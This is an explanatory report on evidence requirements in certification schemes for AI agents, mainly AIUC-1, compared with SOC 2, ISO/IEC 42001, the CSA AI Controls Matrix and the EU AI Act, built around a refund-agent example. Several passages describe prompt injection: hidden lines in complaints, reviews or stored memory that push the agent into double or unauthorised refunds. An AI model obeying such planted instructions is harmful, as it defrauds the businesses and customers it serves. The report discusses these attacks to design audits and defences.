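# Evidence requirements in certification standards for AI agents

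## What it means to certify an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, often through other software. To certify an agent, an outside body checks it against a published list of requirements and issues a certificate if the agent meets them. A business that wants to use another company's agent can then look at the certificate and the report behind it instead of relying only on the maker's word. The most detailed public standard is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched in 2025.

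### How an agent differs from a program and a chatbot

An online retailer might use an agent for customer service. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the delivery date against the returns policy and issues a refund through the payment system. Each request it makes to another program, such as to fetch the order or send the money, is called a tool call.

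An ordinary refund program could also pay this customer. Its programmers would have written rules, such as refunding any order under thirty days old with the "damaged" box ticked, and a tester could check each one. A chatbot with no tools could discuss the lamp and wrongly promise a refund, but it couldn't move any money. The agent combines the chatbot's open-ended input with the refund program's access to money.

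Some familiar safeguards fail against that combination. The security company Mindgard explains in *AIUC-1 Explained* that a tester can identify the behaviours of a traditional application, while an agent chooses at run time which tools to call, and the text it processes can influence that choice. This exposes agents to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads in order to redirect it. A customer might add a line to the complaint that looks like a note from the retailer's staff and tells the agent to refund the order twice. The payment system would pay, because the request would be well formed and come from a program with permission to make it. Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, also lists data leakage, invented answers and weak arrangements for passing a case to a person among the risks in *AIUC-1 Certification*.

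Sigman (2026), a manager at the audit firm Schellman, describes an agent in *What is AIUC-1?* as working in a loop in which it splits a goal into subtasks, uses tools, evaluates the results and adjusts, often making hundreds of decisions before a person sees the output. Engineers can correct a model that makes a bad prediction the next time they train it, but retraining won't recover a refund that an agent has already sent to the wrong account.

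The definition of "agent" is not fully settled. When the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser reviewed AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard did not define the term, so the company applying decided what counted as an agent. AIUC has since offered a definition close to the one above in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC also proposed a separate term, "agentic system", for everything around the agent: prompts, data, permissions, connected tools and the people who supervise it. If a cap on refunds sits in the retailer's payment software, for example, it is part of the system but not the agent.

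### Why certification began in 2025 and 2026

Businesses already had ways to check a software supplier, most commonly a SOC 2 report in the United States. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes SOC 2 as the criteria that licensed accountants use to assess controls over an organisation's information systems. A SOC 2 report on the refund agent's developer might show that former employees lose their passwords promptly, but it would not cover whether a stranger could trick the agent into paying them. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, comes closer. However, Zeltser points out that it covers a company's management system and not how an agent behaves. This gap mattered little while AI products only produced text, but it matters more now that agents act on customers' accounts.

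AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to offer a standard, audits and insurance together. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, likened the standard, AIUC-1, to SOC 2, which had given startups a way to show large customers that they could be trusted. In February 2026, Schellman (2026) announced that it was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering a certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

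Most of the people who describe the gap also sell something to fill it, which is a reason to give their urgency less weight. Zeltser agrees that the gap exists but is more cautious about the remedy, writing that new certifications "start as claims and earn credibility through cycles of scrutiny".

### Standard, law, audit, report, certificate, policy

A standard is a document listing requirements that a company usually follows by choice or because a customer insists. A law binds the company whether or not it seeks certification, and holding a certificate is not in itself a defence. The retailer's agent could pass every test in AIUC-1 and still break consumer law by refusing a refund that the law guarantees. AIUC says that its standard does not replace legal obligations, but requirement E012 of AIUC-1 does require the applicant to document which AI laws apply to it and how it plans to comply.

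In an audit, an auditor examines evidence against the standard and writes a report. In an attestation report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. A SOC 2 report is an attestation report, although people often call the company "SOC 2 certified". The accountant's opinion sometimes includes reservations, so the customer has to read it.

ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. A declaration is an attestation a company makes about itself. Certification is an attestation by an independent third party about a product or system. Accreditation is a third party's attestation about the competence and impartiality of organizations that assess conformity. The European data project Gaia-X reproduces these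 definitions in its glossary entries *Attestation*, *Certification* and *Accreditation*. The *Attestation* entry includes a note that the assurance does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

If an agent exposes customers' personal details, an insurance policy may pay compensation, depending on its terms, but a certificate does not. The two are easy to confuse because AIUC offers both. Goldman reported Kvist's view that systems that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay lower premiums for cars with airbags.

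### Requirements, controls and evidence

A requirement in a standard is an outcome that the applicant must achieve. For example, D003 of AIUC-1, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", requires safeguards that prevent tool calls from executing unauthorised actions, accessing restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope, but does not specify how to achieve this. A control is a specific safeguard or practice that achieves the outcome, and evidence is the material an auditor examines to decide whether the control exists and works.

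In an AIUC example that fits the retailer, the risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The aim is to restrict the agent to approved tools and to its assigned authority and transaction limits. As evidence of safeguards, AIUC looks to the configuration that authorises and validates tools, limits on the rate or size of transactions, and records of tool calls. A company may also add human approval for sensitive actions, which the standard lists as a supplemental control but does not require for certification.

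An assessor then tests the agent by trying to get it to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. A final record lists the criteria for passing, the test's findings, the company's fixes and the remaining risk. According to AIUC, the business using the agent, not the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

### Design and operating effectiveness

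A control can be well designed and still fail in use. Auditors therefore check whether its design would meet the requirement if everyone followed it, and whether it worked in practice over time, which they call operating effectiveness. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers design at a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period of months.

If the refund agent's configuration shows a spending limit on 1 March, that is good evidence that the limit existed that day. But an engineer could lift it in April to clear a backlog of complaints and forget to restore it. The written policy and the copy of the configuration in the audit folder would still include the limit. An auditor would discover the lapse only from evidence that covers April, such as the configuration's change history or a log of refund amounts.

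A control can also operate as intended and still be badly designed. For example, a limit on each refund may work perfectly for a year while the agent pays one large bogus claim in several small instalments. Logs showing that the limit held would not satisfy D003, however many there were.

If nobody tried to trick the agent between March and June, the log contains no blocked attempts, and the lack of bad refunds may be due as much to luck as to the safeguard. Adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make an agent misbehave, leak data or exceed its authority, tests the safeguard even when no real attempts occur. AIUC-1 separately requires, in D004, that outside experts test tool calls at least every three months.

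AIUC says that evidence from a real deployment should demonstrate both design and operation. It suggests combining approved procedures, configurations, activity logs, demonstrations, test results, records of repairs and monitoring reports. Procedures and configurations are mostly evidence of design, while logs, repair records and monitoring reports are evidence of operation.

### Who does what

Eight roles recur in agent certification, and one organisation can fill several of them.

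| Role | What it involves | In the refund example, under AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the agent and often applies for the certificate | A software company |
| Deployer | Runs the agent on its own customers and systems | The retailer |
| Standard-setter | Writes and updates the requirements | AIUC |
| Auditor | Examines the evidence and reports on it | An accredited firm, such as Schellman |
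| Tester | Tries to make the agent fail | AIUC |
| Certifier | Reviews the audit and test results and issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Insurer | Covers specified losses | AIUC, with insurance partners |
| Buyer | Decides whether the certificate is reason enough to use the agent | The retailer, before it signs |

The retailer appears twice because a buyer usually becomes a deployer. Some retailers would build their own agent and be the developer as well. The retailer cannot pass on responsibility for the result. AIUC writes that neither certification nor any other assurance transfers accountability from the institution that uses the agent.

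AIUC fills four of the eight roles and also accredits the auditors. Zeltser considers this concentration of roles the most important question about the certificate's worth.

Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced that it had earned full accreditation by auditing Cresta, whose AI platform handles customer service. Under AIUC-1, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC sends the agent thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC also watched Sensiba carry out the Cresta audit, in what the firm calls a "witness audit", before upgrading it from provisional to full status.

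### From scoping to renewal

The details vary by standard. Under AIUC-1 the work runs roughly in this order:

1. **Scoping.** The applicant and the auditor define which agent the certificate will cover, review its architecture and agree what evidence they need.
2. **Gap assessment.** AIUC and the applicant compare existing policies, documents and safeguards with the requirements.
3. **Repair.** The applicant fixes what is missing.
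4. **Testing.** AIUC attacks the agent and records how it responds.
5. **Audit.** The auditor examines the evidence and writes a report.
6. **Certificate.** AIUC reviews the audit and the tests, then issues the certificate or declines to.
7. **Retesting.** AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.
8. **Renewal.** The auditor returns after a year.

The scoping details come from Sensiba's description of its service, and the next four stages follow the sequence in Sigman's article. Sigman estimates that most organisations take four to eight weeks to go from gap assessment to completed audit. This short period limits what an auditor can conclude about how controls operate. A control that the developer adds in the third week has at most about five weeks of records when the audit closes, so the quarterly retests and the next annual audit are the first chance to check over a longer period whether it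 keeps working.

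## Choosing a standard and what each asks an applicant to prove

The applicant must first choose a standard. The developer of the refund agent could apply for an AIUC-1 certificate, commission a SOC 2 report, seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification, or assess itself against the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. If the developer sells certain sensitive kinds of AI in the European Union, the EU's AI Act also requires it to complete a conformity assessment, a legal procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Of these, AIUC-1 bears most directly on whether a particular agent is safe to use.

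### The six areas of AIUC-1

AIUC attached the full list of requirements and controls, as released on 15 July 2026, to its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The list contains 53 numbered requirements, two of which AIUC has retired, leaving 51 active.

| Area | Active requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
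| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach; keep one customer's data from another |
| B. Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection; prevent actions outside the agent's authority |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test before deployment; prevent harmful or off-topic replies |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers; restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; log activity; tell users that they are dealing with AI |
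| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

The evidence an applicant needs varies by requirement. For E011, a developer needs an up-to-date record of where its AI processes data. D003, on unsafe tool calls, requires restrictions that work inside the agent's software. Six requirements, including D004, call for outside experts to test the agent every quarter. Aguardic, a software vendor, similarly tells applicants that automated technical controls can enforce some of the requirements, while others depend only on having the right documents and processes. A company with its paperwork in order may therefore be further from a certificate than its checklist suggests.

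### "Should" controls and "may" controls

AIUC-1 divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds", which are the core of what an applicant has to show, and "mays", which are supplemental. The July release has roughly 120 "should" controls and 65 "may" controls. The labels can mislead anyone used to ISO standards, where "shall" marks an obligation and "should" only a recommendation.

Under D003, the tool authorisation, transaction limits and tool-call records from the refund example are "should" controls. Human approval of sensitive operations and periodic review of how the agent uses its tools are "may" controls. AIUC can therefore certify a refund agent that pays out up to its limit without a person approving any payment.

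Two "may" controls under E015, the logging requirement, matter just as much when something goes wrong. The first is a record of the full chain of an agent's actions, including the details and results of each tool call, any work it delegated to other agents and any approvals it received. The second is tamper-evident storage, which makes later changes to the log detectable. E015's "should" controls cover recording inputs, processing steps and outputs, and storing logs with access controls and suitable retention periods. Suppose the refund agent asks a second agent to judge a photo of the broken lamp, and the second agent is fooled. The developer's logs could meet the "should" controls and still leave an investigator unsure what the second agent received, or whether an engineer had since deleted a line.

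There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. AIUC-1 covers both agents that answer questions about opening hours and agents that move money, and requiring a person to approve every sensitive action would make some of them much less useful. Tamper-evident storage may also be a heavy burden for a small developer whose agent can do little harm. But the flexibility means that two certified agents can have quite different safeguards, and a buyer cannot tell from the certificate alone which "may" controls the developer chose.

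AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board goes further than its standard. AIUC recommended that every agent in a financial institution have a unique identity, that execution records include tool calls with their results and the permissions the agent used, and that staff be able to pause the system and test that the pause works. In AIUC-1, unique agent identities and full execution records are "may" controls. The two are consistent because the advice was for financial firms, where mistakes can be expensive, but a bank that wants those safeguards will have to ask for them separately.

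Some whole requirements are optional too. In mapping its standard to the Board's proposals, AIUC treats at least five as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring across risk categories (C008), letting users give feedback and intervene (C009), running a quality management system (E013) and documenting how the system works (E017). An applicant may therefore have to meet fewer than the 51 active requirements. AIUC keeps the binding designations, and the rules on which requirements apply to which agents, in its online registry.

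Vendors' guides can make the standard sound stricter than it is. Prediction Guard's *AI Governance Audit Readiness Checklist* tells applicants that an AIUC-1 assessor will ask for "a named matrix with specific owners" for each AI system. E004 in the July text requires an accountable person to approve each type of significant change, but it says only that a company "can" use a formal chart of responsibilities. An applicant could therefore meet E004 with a simpler list of approvers and the approvals they gave, though a matrix may be a convenient way to organise the evidence.

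### Evidence from the model's developer

F001 concerns the use of AI for cyberattacks, and F002 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The core evidence for both comes from a company other than the applicant, because the only "should" control under each is test results from the developer of the foundation model, the general-purpose model the agent runs on. Detecting and blocking dangerous requests from the agent's own users is a "may" control.

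This is partly a matter of expertise. A ten-person company that makes a refund agent has no safe way to test whether the underlying model could help someone produce a nerve agent, while a large AI laboratory can hire specialists to run that test. But the laboratory tests only the model, usually before the applicant has built anything with it. The applicant may then retrain the model on its own data or connect it to a tool that runs code, and either change could weaken the safeguards the laboratory measured or make a failure more harmful.

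AIUC itself made this argument to the Financial Stability Board, writing that an assessment of the foundation model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". The weakness matters little for the refund agent but much more for an agent that writes and runs code on the open internet. AIUC-1 partly addresses it in C012, under which outside experts test for other high-risk outputs that the applicant lists in its own risk classification. If the maker of a coding agent lists help with cyberattacks, the testers should cover it. Otherwise, the laboratory's results may be the only evidence the auditor sees on the subject.

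### How AIUC-1 has changed

AIUC revises the standard quarterly. In the first quarter of 2026, it merged E007 (documenting approvals of system changes) into E004, and E014 (sharing transparency reports) into E017. Sharing such reports is now a "may" control within an optional requirement. In April, AIUC changed what evidence it accepts.

The number of active requirements has also risen. After the first-quarter merger, Aguardic counted 51 numbered requirements, of which 49 were active, with seven in data and privacy. The July release has eight in data and privacy, including the new A008, on preventing leaks of passwords and other credentials. The other addition is probably B010, on secure patterns in code that an agent writes. Both are relevant to agents that log in to other services or produce software. The figure of 51 in articles from early 2026 includes the two retired requirements, while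 the July figure of 51 excludes them.

The July filing refers readers to AIUC's registry and changelog for the current text. On a quarterly schedule, another release would come in October 2026, so an applicant should check those sources before relying on the July numbers. A developer that passed in February did not have to meet A008, so its certificate is not directly comparable with one from August. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that an assurance record should state which version of the criteria the assessor used.

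### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

The SOC 2 criteria cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant may inspect access lists, change records and logs, and for a Type 2 report will test samples from the months it covers. This can produce good evidence that only authorised engineers can change the refund limit, but the accountant does not normally test the agent's behaviour.

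The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria, and its working group is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). A company that starts now should expect to work with the existing criteria. The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

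ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. The applicant assesses its risks, decides which of the standard's listed controls it needs and justifies any it leaves out. An auditor then reviews documents such as risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews, and interviews staff to check whether they follow the policies and routines. The auditor may ask how the applicant tests its agents, but does not have to test an agent by attacking it.

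National accreditation bodies outside the scheme check the competence of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Schellman was the first certifier accredited for the standard by ANAB, one such body in the United States. The accreditation behind an ISO certificate is therefore more independent than AIUC's accreditation of its own auditors, although the certificate provides less evidence about any one agent. Danny Manimbo, who leads Schellman's AI practice, describes the two standards as complementary, with AIUC-1 adding technical rigour to ISO's focus on managing risk. Schellman sells both audits, but his description fits the content of the standards.

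### The AI Controls Matrix

Unlike these standards, the AI Controls Matrix sets out separate audit steps for different companies in the supply chain. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* covers companies that develop and train models, and directs auditors to evidence about training data, secure development and the management of models over their lifetime. A laboratory that had gone through such an audit could give its customers the audit's findings as well as test results.

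For companies that build applications on those models, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has auditors mostly review work the company has already done. Auditors check whether the scope of the company's audits explicitly includes its AI functions, review its contracts, and look at how it handles legal violations such as misuse of data. If an application has human users, they also look for records of accessibility and usability testing.

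The retailer also has its own guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*. Auditors following it confirm that an independent assessment takes place at least once a year, that it includes third-party services, and that the people who run the AI systems do not control it. AIUC-1 focuses mainly on a particular agent, so the matrix better suits a retailer that wants to examine its use of AI across several suppliers.

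CSA launched STAR for AI, its assurance programme for the matrix, in October 2025. The programme launched with two levels. In the first, a company publishes answers to a questionnaire about its own controls. The second builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The first level is useful for comparing suppliers, but the answers are the company's own claims.

CSA also helped develop AIUC-1. CSA's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, which was open for review until 28 December 2025, is meant to help organisations with an AIUC-1 certificate meet version 1.0 of the matrix. AIUC-1 and the matrix have both changed since, so a company using the mapping should check newer items such as A008 by hand.

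### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's most demanding rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used to select job applicants or judge who should get credit. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but if the developer adapted its software to rank candidates for warehouse jobs, the new agent probably would be.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and prepare technical documentation. The system must record events automatically, allow human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system. Several of these duties overlap with optional parts of AIUC-1. For example, E013 lists risk management, control of changes and monitoring after release, which are similar to the requirements in Article 17. An agent can be certified under AIUC-1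 without E013, but the provider of a high-risk agent is legally required to have a quality management system.

Most providers of high-risk systems will not need a review by a "notified body", an independent assessor that an EU country has designated, although Prediction Guard tells readers to prepare for one. For uses such as recruitment and credit, the provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system conforms and applies the CE mark. Some biometric systems do need a notified body's review, and AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through the checks that already apply to that product. So although the Act is law, it requires less outside scrutiny for many agents than AIUC-1 does.

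The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

The delay also gives the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, time to finish the technical standards that support the Act. One of them, prEN 18286 on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. Once the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. Neither a draft nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates that presumption. A company can still use drafts for planning if it allows for changes in the final text.

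### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Main evidence | Tests of the agent's behaviour | Who issues the result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent or group of agents | Policies, code, configuration, logs and test results | AIUC tests before certification and every quarter | AIUC, after an audit by a firm it accredits | July 2026 release, subject to quarterly revision |
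| SOC 2 | A company's controls over a system it describes | Control records, covering a period of months for Type 2 | Not normally | A licensed accountant, as an opinion | Draft criteria open for comment until 15 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system for AI | Risk assessments, policies, internal audits and interviews | The auditor reviews the company's own process | A certification body, which may be accredited | 2023 edition |
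| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | A company as model provider, application provider or customer | Questionnaire answers, contracts, test and incident records | Auditors review the company's own tests | The company itself at level one; level two builds on ISO/IEC 42001 | Version 1.1 audit guidelines |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system and its provider's quality system | Technical documentation, risk records and test results | Mostly the provider's own tests | Usually the provider; a notified body in some cases | Duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

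### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that many companies treat as a reference, but it offers no certificate for AI agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about securing agents, and in February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. That month NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive permission to act. These documents contain no requirements that an auditor could check an agent against.

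NIST's older AI guidance is similar. As Zeltser notes, its AI Risk Management Framework offers no direct path to certification, and its Cyber AI Profile, released as a draft in 2025, is also guidance on managing risk. NIST does not support a supplier's claim that its agent is "NIST certified" based on these documents.

NIST still influences certification through the standards that borrow from it. AIUC's proposed definition of an agent broadly follows NIST's, and B001, on adversarial testing, suggests NIST's classification of attacks as a starting point. The July text still refers to the 2023 edition, although NIST issued a new one in March 2025. If the agent initiative leads to detailed guidance on identity and permissions, AIUC could use it to make its "may" control on agent identity more specific.

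### Which standard suits which company

A small vendor with one agent should probably start with the standard its customers ask for, which in the United States is often SOC 2. If customers also ask about the agent itself, AIUC-1 is the natural addition, and some of its requirements allow for company size. For example, an existing employee can lead the response to a security breach, and legal compliance plans need only suit the company's size and operations. Organisations with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

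The main drawback of AIUC-1 for a small vendor is that the work continues after certification, with quarterly tests and changing requirements. If the vendor's agent only answers questions from a public help page, a SOC 2 report and CSA's self-assessment may be enough for now. If the agent can issue refunds, the case for outside testing is much stronger. ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder to justify for a company with ten staff and a single AI product, unless a customer insists on it.

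Large platforms tend to combine standards. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, added AIUC-1 to its SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, added AIUC-1 to ISO/IEC 42001, and Schellman audited it against both. UiPath's products went through more than 2,000 test scenarios. This combination suits a company with many AI products, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the company manages all of them and AIUC-1 covers particular ones. Sensiba says the standards overlap on governance and data security, so a company can work on both at once and reuse some of the work.

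These examples come from the companies' own announcements and show that the combination is practical, but not that it prevents failures. Both companies also have a stake in AIUC-1, since UiPath is a founding technical contributor and Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits. If customers build their own agents on a platform, a certificate for the platform's products does not cover the instructions and permissions those customers add. E017 includes a "may" control for documenting which security duties belong to the platform and which to the customer, and a large platform would benefit from adopting it.

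A seller of high-risk systems in the EU should begin with the AI Act and treat everything else as support. The provider of a recruitment agent, for example, should prepare its technical documentation and quality system before December 2027, using the draft European standards as a guide. ISO/IEC 42001 can supply some of the management routines. AIUC-1 can supply outside test results, which are valuable because the provider will usually be assessing itself. A provider that applies for AIUC-1 should select the optional requirements on quality management, user intervention and system documentation, and the "may" controls on human approval and full execution records, since these come closest to what the Act will require.

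## Defining the system to be certified

Whichever standard a company chooses, it has to specify exactly what will be assessed. Suppose a software company builds three agents on the same model. The first reads a retailer's help pages and answers questions. The second can also look up orders, so a successful prompt injection could expose a customer's address. The third can also pay refunds, so the same attack could cost the retailer money. A buyer would learn very little about the third agent from a certificate that named only the model or only the company.

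Test results are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) argues that even technically rigorous evaluations offer little insight when evaluators report them selectively or obscurely. If a tester reports that an agent never paid an unauthorised refund, the reader needs to know whether the agent had a working payment tool during the test. Older certification schemes already tie certificates to a named system. HITRUST, an information security certifier, states in *Significant Changes* that its certification is valid only for the systems, facilities and supporting infrastructure in scope.

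### What belongs inside the boundary

In its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC listed the model as only one of the parts of an agentic system that an assessment may need to cover.

The scope should give the model's exact version, because a provider can change the model without changing its name. Levy and Berger (2026) point out in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* that such a change can make an agent worse even if its owner has changed nothing. They write about agents that office staff build without programmers, but a commercial developer that uses an outside provider's model faces the same problem.

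The instructions include the standing text that the developer gives the model, the retailer's policies and any filters on the model's inputs or outputs. The same model would give different refunds if told to "resolve complaints quickly" than if told to "refuse if in doubt". The developer can record a cryptographic hash of the text without publishing it. The hash is a short code that changes if the text changes, so an auditor can later confirm that the instructions are the same.

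The refund agent reads order records, the returns policy and whatever the customer sends. Only the retailer's staff can edit the policy, but anyone can hide instructions in a complaint. If the developer later lets the agent read product reviews, strangers could hide instructions there too. An agent that keeps notes on each customer could also store a planted instruction on Monday and act on it on Thursday, in a conversation that looks innocent. The scope should therefore state what the agent remembers and for how long.

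The scope should list the operations the agent can use, not only the names of its tools, because a single connection to a payment service may allow it to issue refunds, charge cards and change bank details. In AIUC-1, requirement D003 restricts the agent's tool calls, and a separate requirement, B006, restricts the services and systems it can reach.

The agent also needs an account. If it borrows a manager's, it gains the manager's permissions, and the payment log may not show which of them issued a refund. Permissions can also pass between agents. When the refund agent sends a photo of the broken lamp to a second agent, that agent should not gain permission to pay. The second agent still belongs inside the boundary, because its answer helps decide whether the refund is paid. AIUC-1 covers inherited permissions only in a "may" control, under A003.

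For each human approval point, the scope should state the threshold, the role of the person who decides and what happens if nobody answers. If the system pays automatically after an hour without an answer, the approval step offers little protection.

The protection a limit gives depends on the unit it applies to. Capping refunds at $200 per order, rather than per refund, stops an attacker from splitting one large claim into smaller ones. Combined with a maximum of 50 refunds a day, the cap also means the agent can refund at most $10,000 a day without a person's involvement. AIUC suggests that financial institutions monitor this kind of exposure, along with the time they need to detect and reverse mistakes. If the retailer reviews its refunds only once a week, it could lose $70,000 before anyone notices.

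The environment covers where the agent runs, which outside companies it relies on, and how staff monitor it and shut it down. A copy of the agent on a test server may have a dummy payment system and looser permissions, so results from the copy may not hold for the real agent. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs, AIUC runs its attacks against the applicant's production system, the one customers use.

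A scope should also name an owner. Levy and Berger describe an agent that staff built in the legal department of a major aerospace company. Once the agent was handling sensitive work, someone asked how the department would know if it stopped working correctly and who would get the alert, and nobody could answer.

### A scope statement for the refund agent

The boundary describes what the system consists of. The operating envelope describes what the business has authorised it to do: the tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which it may work. The payment tool is inside the refund agent's boundary, but a $450 refund that nobody approved is outside its envelope. A scope statement should set out both, and for the refund agent it could be as short as this:

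> This assessment covers version 2.3 of the refund agent in the retailer's online shop, including the model and instructions at the versions in the test report, the returns policy, the photo-checking agent and the approval queue. The agent handles written refund requests. The only customer data it can read are order records and what customers send, and it keeps no memory between conversations. Its own account in the payment system allows it only to refund the original payment method. The agent may refund up to $200 per order and make at most 50 refunds a day. A member of the customer service team must approve any refund beyond either limit, and if nobody responds, the agent does not pay. The agent may not charge cards, issue store credit or change account details. The assessment does not cover telephone service, other shops that use the agent, the retailer's other AI products or the payment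 company's internal systems.

The final two paragraphs of the statement exclude things for different reasons. The assessor does not have to test the payment company's internal systems, but the certificate then provides no assurance about them. Card charges still need testing because the agent must not make them. The assessor should try to trick the agent into charging a card, and the developer should be able to show that the agent's account lacks permission to do so.

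If the retailer later raises the cap to $1,000, the statement will no longer describe the system the assessor tested, and the retailer will have to consider what to retest.

### How scope decides which requirements apply

Under AIUC-1, an agent's requirements depend partly on its capabilities. Limebear writes that there are set requirements for voice generation, automation, code generation and text generation. AIUC also considers the system's architecture and the setting in which it runs. The refund agent writes text and takes actions, so the rules on tool calls are very important, but it generates no code, so B010, on secure patterns in generated code, would not be relevant. If the retailer put the agent on its telephone line, the control on telling callers that they are speaking to an AI would become relevant, and testers would need to attack the agent by voice.

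The applicant's list of risks also shapes the tests that outside experts run under C012. Under C001, the applicant must base that list on what the system can do and where it runs. If the retailer's list omits refund fraud by people impersonating staff, the testers may not test for it under C012, though D004 still requires them to look for unauthorised tool calls.

When a company with many agents submits its riskiest first, Sigman defines those as the agents with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the most serious consequences if they fail. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has a broader, less specific scope. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that the company defines its AI management system and its associated roles. That scope could include the team responsible for the refund agent without listing any of the agent's tools.

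### Dividing duties between platform and deployer

Many businesses configure an agent on someone else's platform, so no single company controls everything inside the boundary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes the company that builds an AI application accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it offers. The Alliance makes the customer responsible for controls within its own organisation. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that develop, train and distribute the underlying models.

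For the refund agent, the software company and the retailer might divide the work like this:

| Part of the system | Software company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Records the version and gives notice of changes | Decides whether a change needs new tests |
| Instructions | Writes and protects the standing instructions | Supplies an accurate returns policy |
| Order records | Enforces the access rules | Grants access to order records only |
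| Refund cap | Builds a cap that the agent cannot override | Sets it at $200 and controls who can raise it |
| Human approval | Holds the payment until someone decides | Provides approvers with enough time to look |
| Tool-call records | Records every call | Reviews refunds and reports suspicious ones |

Each company can do its part well and still leave the system unsafe. For example, the software company may build a cap that works, and the retailer may then set it too high, at $20,000. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate can inform a customer's checks but does not show that the customer has configured its own use properly. AIUC-1 does not require a written division of duties between platform and deployer, so a retailer that wants one should ask for it in the contract.

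The deployer can also certify its own configuration. Limebear says companies building on ElevenLabs' agent platform start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements already met and typically finish in four weeks. Immobiliare.it, Italy's largest property website, certified a voice agent that answers property inquiries. Its engineers configured the tests in less than two hours.

Reusing the platform's evidence makes sense, since an auditor learns little from checking the same encryption for every customer. But ElevenLabs has a commercial reason to make certification sound easy, and the 75% is a share of requirements, not weighted by risk. Much of the danger in the refund agent comes from the tools the retailer connects and the limits it sets, and the platform's evidence cannot show whether those are safe.

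### The dispute over what counts as an agent

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, from April 2026, Zeltser objected that AIUC-1 did not define "AI agent" and that it let the vendor choose which agent to certify and which tools, data flows and deployment context the audit covered. Zeltser noted that SOC 2 raises the same question about scope, so this weakness predates AIUC-1.

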